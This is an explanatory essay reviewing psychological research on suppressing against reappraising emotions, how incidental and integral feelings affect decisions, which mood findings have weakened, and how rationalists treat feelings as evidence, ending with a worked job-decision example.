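An employer who hires the top scorer may still like another candidate better. They could hide that feeling (suppression), think about the candidates differently until it fades (reappraisal), or ask what it is based on and count it as evidence if the answer is relevant to the job. The American psychologist James Gross has compared suppression and reappraisal in experiments since the 1990s.

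### Keeping a straight face

In *Emotion regulation*, Gross (2002) distinguishes ways of controlling an emotion by how early they act. A person interprets a situation, and feelings, facial expressions and bodily changes follow. Reappraisal changes the interpretation, so it should weaken everything that comes after. Suppression acts later, when the response is under way.

In 1993 Gross and Robert Levenson showed 85 people a short, disgusting film and told some of them to hide their feelings from anyone observing them. Those people's faces showed less disgust, but they reported feeling as much as the others, and measures such as skin conductance suggested that their bodies were working harder. Gross repeated the experiment in 1998 with 120 people and added a group who were told to watch with detachment. This group also showed less disgust, but they reported feeling less of it, without the extra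 bodily strain.

Jane Richards and Gross then tested whether hiding a feeling uses up attention, in three studies published in 2000. In the first, people who hid their feelings during a film remembered its details less well than people who simply watched. In the second, some participants suppressed their feelings while viewing slides and others reappraised them, and only suppression harmed memory. In the third, people who usually suppressed their feelings had worse memories, both by their own account and on a test, but people who usually reappraised did not.

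The likely explanation is that people hiding a feeling keep checking their own faces and so attend less to what is in front of them. This would matter to a patient trying to look brave while a surgeon explains the options. Richards, Butler and Gross, in *Emotion regulation in romantic relationships*, likewise predicted that partners who hide their feelings in a tense conversation would remember less of what was said. Hiding feelings can also affect the other person. Emily Butler, Gross and colleagues asked pairs of women who had never met to discuss an upsetting film. When one woman hid her feelings, her partner's blood pressure rose.

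### What larger studies found

The comparison may have been unfair to suppression. Ortner and de Koning (2013), in *Effects of Regulating Positive Emotions through Reappraisal and Suppression*, pointed out that earlier memory tests often asked about information connected with the upsetting pictures. Someone trying to see an injured man's situation in a better light will probably think about his job and how the accident happened, and so rehearse the answers.

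Greenaway, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do Expressive Suppression and Cognitive Reappraisal Affect Memory?*, ran four experiments with about 1,200 people each. Participants looked at pictures while hearing words, and later had to recognize both. About a third had to keep a straight face, a third reappraised and a third did neither. When the pictures were unpleasant, those who kept a straight face recognized the words slightly less well, scoring 0.70 against 0.73 in one experiment and 0.74 against 0.77 in another. When the pictures were pleasant, word recognition did not differ significantly. Suppression did not significantly harm memory for the pictures themselves in any of the experiments, compared with doing neither.

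The reported effect sizes for the two significant results were d = 0.03 and d = 0.10, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Psychologists usually call even 0.2 small. In the first experiment, reappraisal impaired word memory as much as suppression did. These findings call for some caution, because the instructions in that experiment barely changed how people felt, and photographs on a screen are milder than a real quarrel, where hiding a feeling could impair memory more. Still, the laboratory evidence no longer supports the claim that a person who keeps a straight face will miss much of what is going on.

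The claim that suppression leaves the feeling unchanged has also weakened. Thomas Webb, Eleanor Miles and Paschal Sheeran combined 306 experimental comparisons in 2012 and found that reappraisal changed emotion by about d = 0.36 on average, and hiding the expression of emotion changed it by 0.32. Their measure combined people's reported feelings with their facial and bodily responses, so part of the 0.32 reflects people's success in keeping a straight face. Trying not to have the feeling at all had almost no effect (−0.04), and trying not to think about its cause seemed to backfire slightly (−0.12). *Conceal and Don't Feel as Much?* describes two newer studies in which the same people felt less negative emotion when told to hide it than when told to respond naturally.

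Some of the evidence for reappraisal is also under dispute. Researchers often measure reappraisal by a brain wave that grows when people see upsetting pictures and shrinks when they reappraise them. *Emotion regulation or dual task?* reports an experiment in which the wave was smaller than during free viewing whether people were trying to weaken the emotion or strengthen it. If that result holds, the shrinking probably reflects the effort of following an instruction rather than control of the feeling.

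Reappraisal is still probably the better way to calm down, but it has another drawback that memory tests can't measure. A soothing interpretation can work whether or not it is true, so reappraisal can reduce distress by making someone's beliefs less accurate. In one of the experiments by Greenaway and colleagues, participants were to tell themselves that help was on the way for the people in the pictures, without evidence that it was. In a later experiment, participants instead looked at the pictures with the detached interest of a medical professional, which requires no false belief. This reduced negative feeling by d = 0.33 compared with simply watching.

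Feeling better can also remove a reason to act. Brett Ford and colleagues found that opponents of Donald Trump who reappraised their distress after the 2016 election felt less upset but were less inclined to take political action.

Few researchers have directly measured how suppressing or rethinking a feeling affects decisions. In 2010 Renata Heilman and colleagues frightened or disgusted people and then had them play a game in which each pump of an on-screen balloon earned money unless the balloon burst. People who had rethought the emotion took more risks than those who had suppressed it. This helped them because most people stop pumping too early in that game. In a game where caution earned more, taking more risks would have cost them money.

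### Feelings from somewhere else

An integral emotion arises from the decision itself, such as an investor's fear of losing the money at stake, while an incidental emotion carries over from something unrelated. Lerner, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Emotion and Decision Making*, reviewed 35 years of research on both. They accept that integral emotion is often a good guide and sometimes a bad one. Incidental emotion is not a good guide, because an investor's fear of giving a speech tomorrow contains no information about the investment.

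The best-supported example is that frightened people see more danger. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Jennifer Lerner and others gave each person in a nationally representative sample of Americans one of two real news stories, either a frightening one about the threat of anthrax or an infuriating one about people abroad celebrating the attacks. Readers of the frightening story then judged risks to be greater than readers of the infuriating one did, including risks unrelated to terrorism. Both groups were judging the same risks, so at least one group was wrong, though the experiment can't show which.

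Lerner and colleagues attribute the difference to the view of events that comes with each emotion. An angry person feels certain about what happened and who is to blame, while a frightened person feels uncertain and not in control. These attitudes affect judgments about other things. This explanation is better than the older idea that bad moods make people pessimistic, because anger is unpleasant yet made people more optimistic.

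In 2020, Sara Wake and colleagues combined research on fear from 68 samples totaling more than 9,500 people. Fear was associated with higher estimates of risk and more cautious choices, with an average correlation of 0.22. Results varied a lot between studies, some of which compared anxious people with calm ones instead of inducing fear. The average is still large enough to matter to someone who makes many decisions while frightened. *Understanding Risky Behavior* reports less consistent findings from research that simply compares positive with negative emotions.

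Sadness can also make people less willing to wait for money. In studies that Lerner and colleagues describe, the typical sad participant accepted 13% to 34% less money than the typical participant in a neutral mood to avoid a three-month wait.

Hunger can have a similar effect on anger. In research by Jennifer MacCormack and Kristen Lindquist, described in NPR's *How Hunger Pangs Make Nice People Hangry* (2018), hungry people reacted much more strongly to negative images than people who had eaten recently. Elizabeth Davis, a psychologist who did not work on the study, told NPR that hunger has this effect only when something unpleasant also happens. Hunger makes people slightly unhappy without their noticing, and they blame the whole feeling on whatever has just annoyed them. People who were aware of their emotions seemed less prone to this.

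Knowing where a feeling comes from can help, but not reliably. In an experiment that Lerner and colleagues report, angry participants who expected to justify their decisions to experts were as angry as the others, but their anger had less effect on the punishments they chose. In another, disgusted participants got rid of their possessions even after researchers warned them that disgust makes people want to get rid of things. Paying people for good decisions doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Lerner and colleagues are more hopeful about changing the circumstances, for instance through the waiting periods that some American states require before someone can buy a gun.

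### Mood findings that have weakened

The most famous experiment on mistaking the source of a mood now looks much less reliable than it once did. In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published a study in which an interviewer telephoned students on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Students said they were more satisfied on sunny days, unless the interviewer first mentioned the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people treat their mood as information about their lives, and stop doing so once they notice another cause for the mood.

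Lerner and colleagues call this study seminal. But in 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless examined five years of answers from more than a million Americans and found that most kinds of weather had no connection with life satisfaction, and the rest had tiny effects. A student's mood may still affect their answer on an awful day, but ordinary rain doesn't seem to be enough. The result also makes it harder to interpret research in which stock markets did slightly better on sunny days, because that research relies on the assumption that sunshine puts investors in a good mood.

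A study of Israeli parole hearings has faced similar criticism. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a meal break. Many people concluded that hunger makes judges harsher. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last in each session. Hunger may still have made the judges harsher, but the order of cases could explain much of the pattern.

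### Strong feelings that deserve distrust

Even an emotion about the decision at hand can mislead. After September 11, many Americans drove instead of flying, and Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the next year as a result. Because their fear was about flying itself, they needed accident statistics to correct it, and asking where the feeling came from would not have helped.

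Anger deserves particular suspicion because angry people are more likely to make a mistake and less likely to look for it. Lerner and colleagues describe experiments in which angry people relied more on stereotypes than sad people did. In others, people feeling emotions that involve certainty, such as anger, paid less attention to the quality of an argument and more to who was making it.

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom makes a similar case against empathy, a feeling most people admire. He uses the word to mean feeling what one thinks another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight, which shows whoever is standing in it and leaves everyone else in the dark. People find it easier to feel the pain of someone nearby, attractive or similar to themselves, and nobody can feel the pain of a thousand people a thousand times as strongly as the pain of one.

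Bloom's best evidence is a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues. Participants heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment that would make her life more comfortable. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who had waited longer or needed it more. About a third of those told to listen objectively did so, compared with nearly three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt. The second group had been asked to imagine only Sheri's feelings, and weren't being cruel to the other children.

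The evidence has also weakened for Bloom's claim that people give more to one named victim than to a group or a statistic. When Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 studies of this effect in 2016, the average was very small (a correlation of 0.05). The point about favoritism doesn't depend on this effect.

Bloom recommends compassion, which he describes as caring about people and wanting them to do well without sharing their pain, and he thinks reason should decide how to help. For example, he says patients need a doctor who understands what is wrong more than one who is as frightened as they are. His critics reply that empathy is often what makes people care, and that people can learn to extend it to strangers. They have a point about how concern starts, but someone moved by empathy to give money can still choose a charity by comparing what each one achieves. Bloom's argument is most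 convincing for choices like this.

### Investors who felt more

In *Being Emotional During Decision Making* (2007), Seo and Barrett tested whether the best decision-makers feel little. For 20 business days, 101 members of American investment clubs invested an imaginary $10,000 in 12 real stocks whose names the researchers had hidden. They earned $100 to $1,000 in real money, depending on how well they did. Each day, just before trading, they rated how strongly they felt each of 22 feelings, such as "proud", "nervous" and "calm".

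Myeong-Gu Seo and Lisa Feldman Barrett calculated three things about each person:

1. **Intensity.** This was the average strength of whichever kind of feeling, pleasant or unpleasant, was dominant each day.
2. **Influence on risk.** The researchers checked whether the riskiness of a person's investments went up or down with their feelings. Someone who made bold choices when cheerful and timid ones when gloomy scored badly, and so did someone who did the reverse.
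3. **Differentiation.** If a person's ratings of "sad", "angry" and "nervous" always rose and fell together, that person was probably just feeling bad. If the ratings moved separately, the person was telling the feelings apart.

People with more intense feelings tended to earn better returns (a correlation of 0.23), as did people whose feelings had less influence on how much risk they took (0.27). The two traits were almost unrelated, so people could feel strongly without letting their feelings sway their choices. People who were better at telling their negative feelings apart also tended to keep them from influencing risk (0.23).

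The results fit a sensible picture of someone who feels strongly, knows what the feelings are and doesn't let them influence how much risk to take, but they are weaker than the popular summary suggests. Intensity of feeling accounts for about 5% of the differences in returns, and the influence of feelings on risk for about 7% (the squared correlations). Telling negative feelings apart did not itself go with better returns (correlation −0.14, not significant), so any benefit was indirect. One person's score for influence on risk was also more than six standard deviations below average, and a single extreme case can noticeably change a correlation among 101 people.

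A bigger problem is that success may have produced some of the strong feelings, because participants saw how their investments were doing before they rated their feelings. Luck also has a large effect on returns over twenty days of trading. The participants' average return was slightly below that of the 12 stocks, about what one would expect if few of them had any skill at picking shares.

Related research is mixed. Seo, Goldfarb and Barrett (2010), in *Affect and the Framing Effect Within Individuals Over Time*, also studied 101 investors in a 20-day simulation. They found that people took more risks after losses, but that this tendency shrank or disappeared when they had feelings about the loss. Hinvest, Alsharman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Emotions Benefit Investment Decisions?*, measured skin conductance in 30 people playing trading games. Stronger responses before a decision were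 associated with better or worse results depending on how the share's price was moving. Overall, the research is decent evidence against telling investors to feel nothing, but it doesn't show that they should try to feel more.

### How rationalists use feelings as evidence

People often compare the rationalist community around LessWrong to Spock. Partly in response, one member, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2025), wrote *Generalized Hangriness*, which sets out what he thinks most rationalists believe about emotions. He admits that many would disagree with him.

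Wentworth generalizes from being "hangry". A hungry person who is furious with a colleague is usually wrong about the colleague, but it would be a mistake to ignore the anger, because the person needs to eat. He treats other emotions the same way, as claims that can be true or false, and asks what else a false one might indicate. After three hours of struggling with badly written software, for example, he is angry at the software. The software may really be bad, but his anger is out of proportion because he is tired, and he probably needs a break.

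Wentworth suggests imagining the emotion as a person or a cute animal and asking what is bothering it. Many people know to ask an upset friend "Is that what's really bothering you?" but forget to ask themselves, and the exercise is meant to prompt that question.

Readers of the post raised good objections. One thought that hunger makes complaints disproportionate rather than random, so someone who usually suppresses their annoyance should take note of what upsets them when hungry. Another pointed out that pleasant emotions mislead too, and a third gave the example of love for someone who treats you badly. Applying the idea to other people is also risky, since "you're just hungry" can be a way to brush off a fair complaint. Wentworth answers that the person can eat something and see whether they are still angry, which takes about twenty minutes.

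The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that Galef helped found in 2012, teaches exercises along these lines at its workshops. One, called Murphyjitsu, uses surprise as evidence about a plan:

1. Imagine that some months have passed and the plan has failed.
2. Notice how surprising this feels. If it isn't surprising, ask what most likely went wrong.
3. Change the plan to prevent that, and repeat until failure would come as a shock.

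Another exercise, Focusing, comes from the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin. A person attends to a vague bodily sense that something is wrong and tries out descriptions until one seems to fit. People who practice these exercises clearly think feelings have some value. There is less evidence that the exercises work. The center published a follow-up of its workshop participants in 2015, but it had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the exercises from other changes in people's lives.

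### One decision, step by step

Suppose Maya has until Friday to accept a job managing a small clinic's finances. On Wednesday night she pictures herself accepting, feels awful and is inclined to turn it down. She could use the feeling as evidence in four steps.

1. **Name the feeling.** "Awful" could mean sad, guilty or afraid. Her stomach is tight and her mind is on something that hasn't happened yet, so it is closest to fear.
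2. **State its claim.** She puts it in a sentence that could turn out to be false: "If I take this job, I will fail at it."
3. **Check the claim.** She has done most of the work before. The exception is payroll, which she can learn. She telephones someone who used to have the job, who says that the hours are long but the work is manageable. The claim is probably false.
4. **Look for another cause.** She slept four hours the night before. She also notices that picturing her first day at the clinic hardly bothers her, while picturing herself telling her present boss, who trained her, makes her feel sick.

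On Thursday, after a good night's sleep, she tries again. The first day still seems fine and the conversation with her boss still frightens her. Her fear is reasonable, because the conversation will be unpleasant, but it is about one bad half hour and not about the job. She accepts the job and spends the evening working out what to say to her boss.

If the thought of the first day had still frightened her, she should have taken the fear seriously even if she couldn't explain it. She might have been reacting to something she noticed at the interview, such as a manager who kept changing the subject when she asked why the last person left.

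Some invented numbers show why the lack of sleep matters. Suppose Maya thinks at first that there is a 30% chance the job would be bad for her. When she is rested, she would feel this kind of dread about 60% of bad jobs and 15% of good ones. The dread should then raise her estimate to

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.15) = 63%

When she is exhausted, she would feel it about 80% of bad jobs but also 60% of good ones, and the estimate rises only to

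(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 36%

The same dread is strong evidence on one night and almost worthless on the other, though it may feel identical.

The third step is the easiest to misuse. In *How to Ignore Your Emotions* (2019), a LessWrong writer who posts as Hazard says they had believed since middle school that they handled emotions well, because they never lost their temper. They later concluded that they had mostly trained themselves not to notice what they felt. Someone good at arguing can do this with Maya's method by finding a flaw in the claim, declaring the fear irrational and moving on. They would still be afraid, but would think they had examined the feeling when they had suppressed it. If Maya had stopped after the third step, she would have taken the job without knowing what she was afraid of, and might well have put off telling her boss until the last day.
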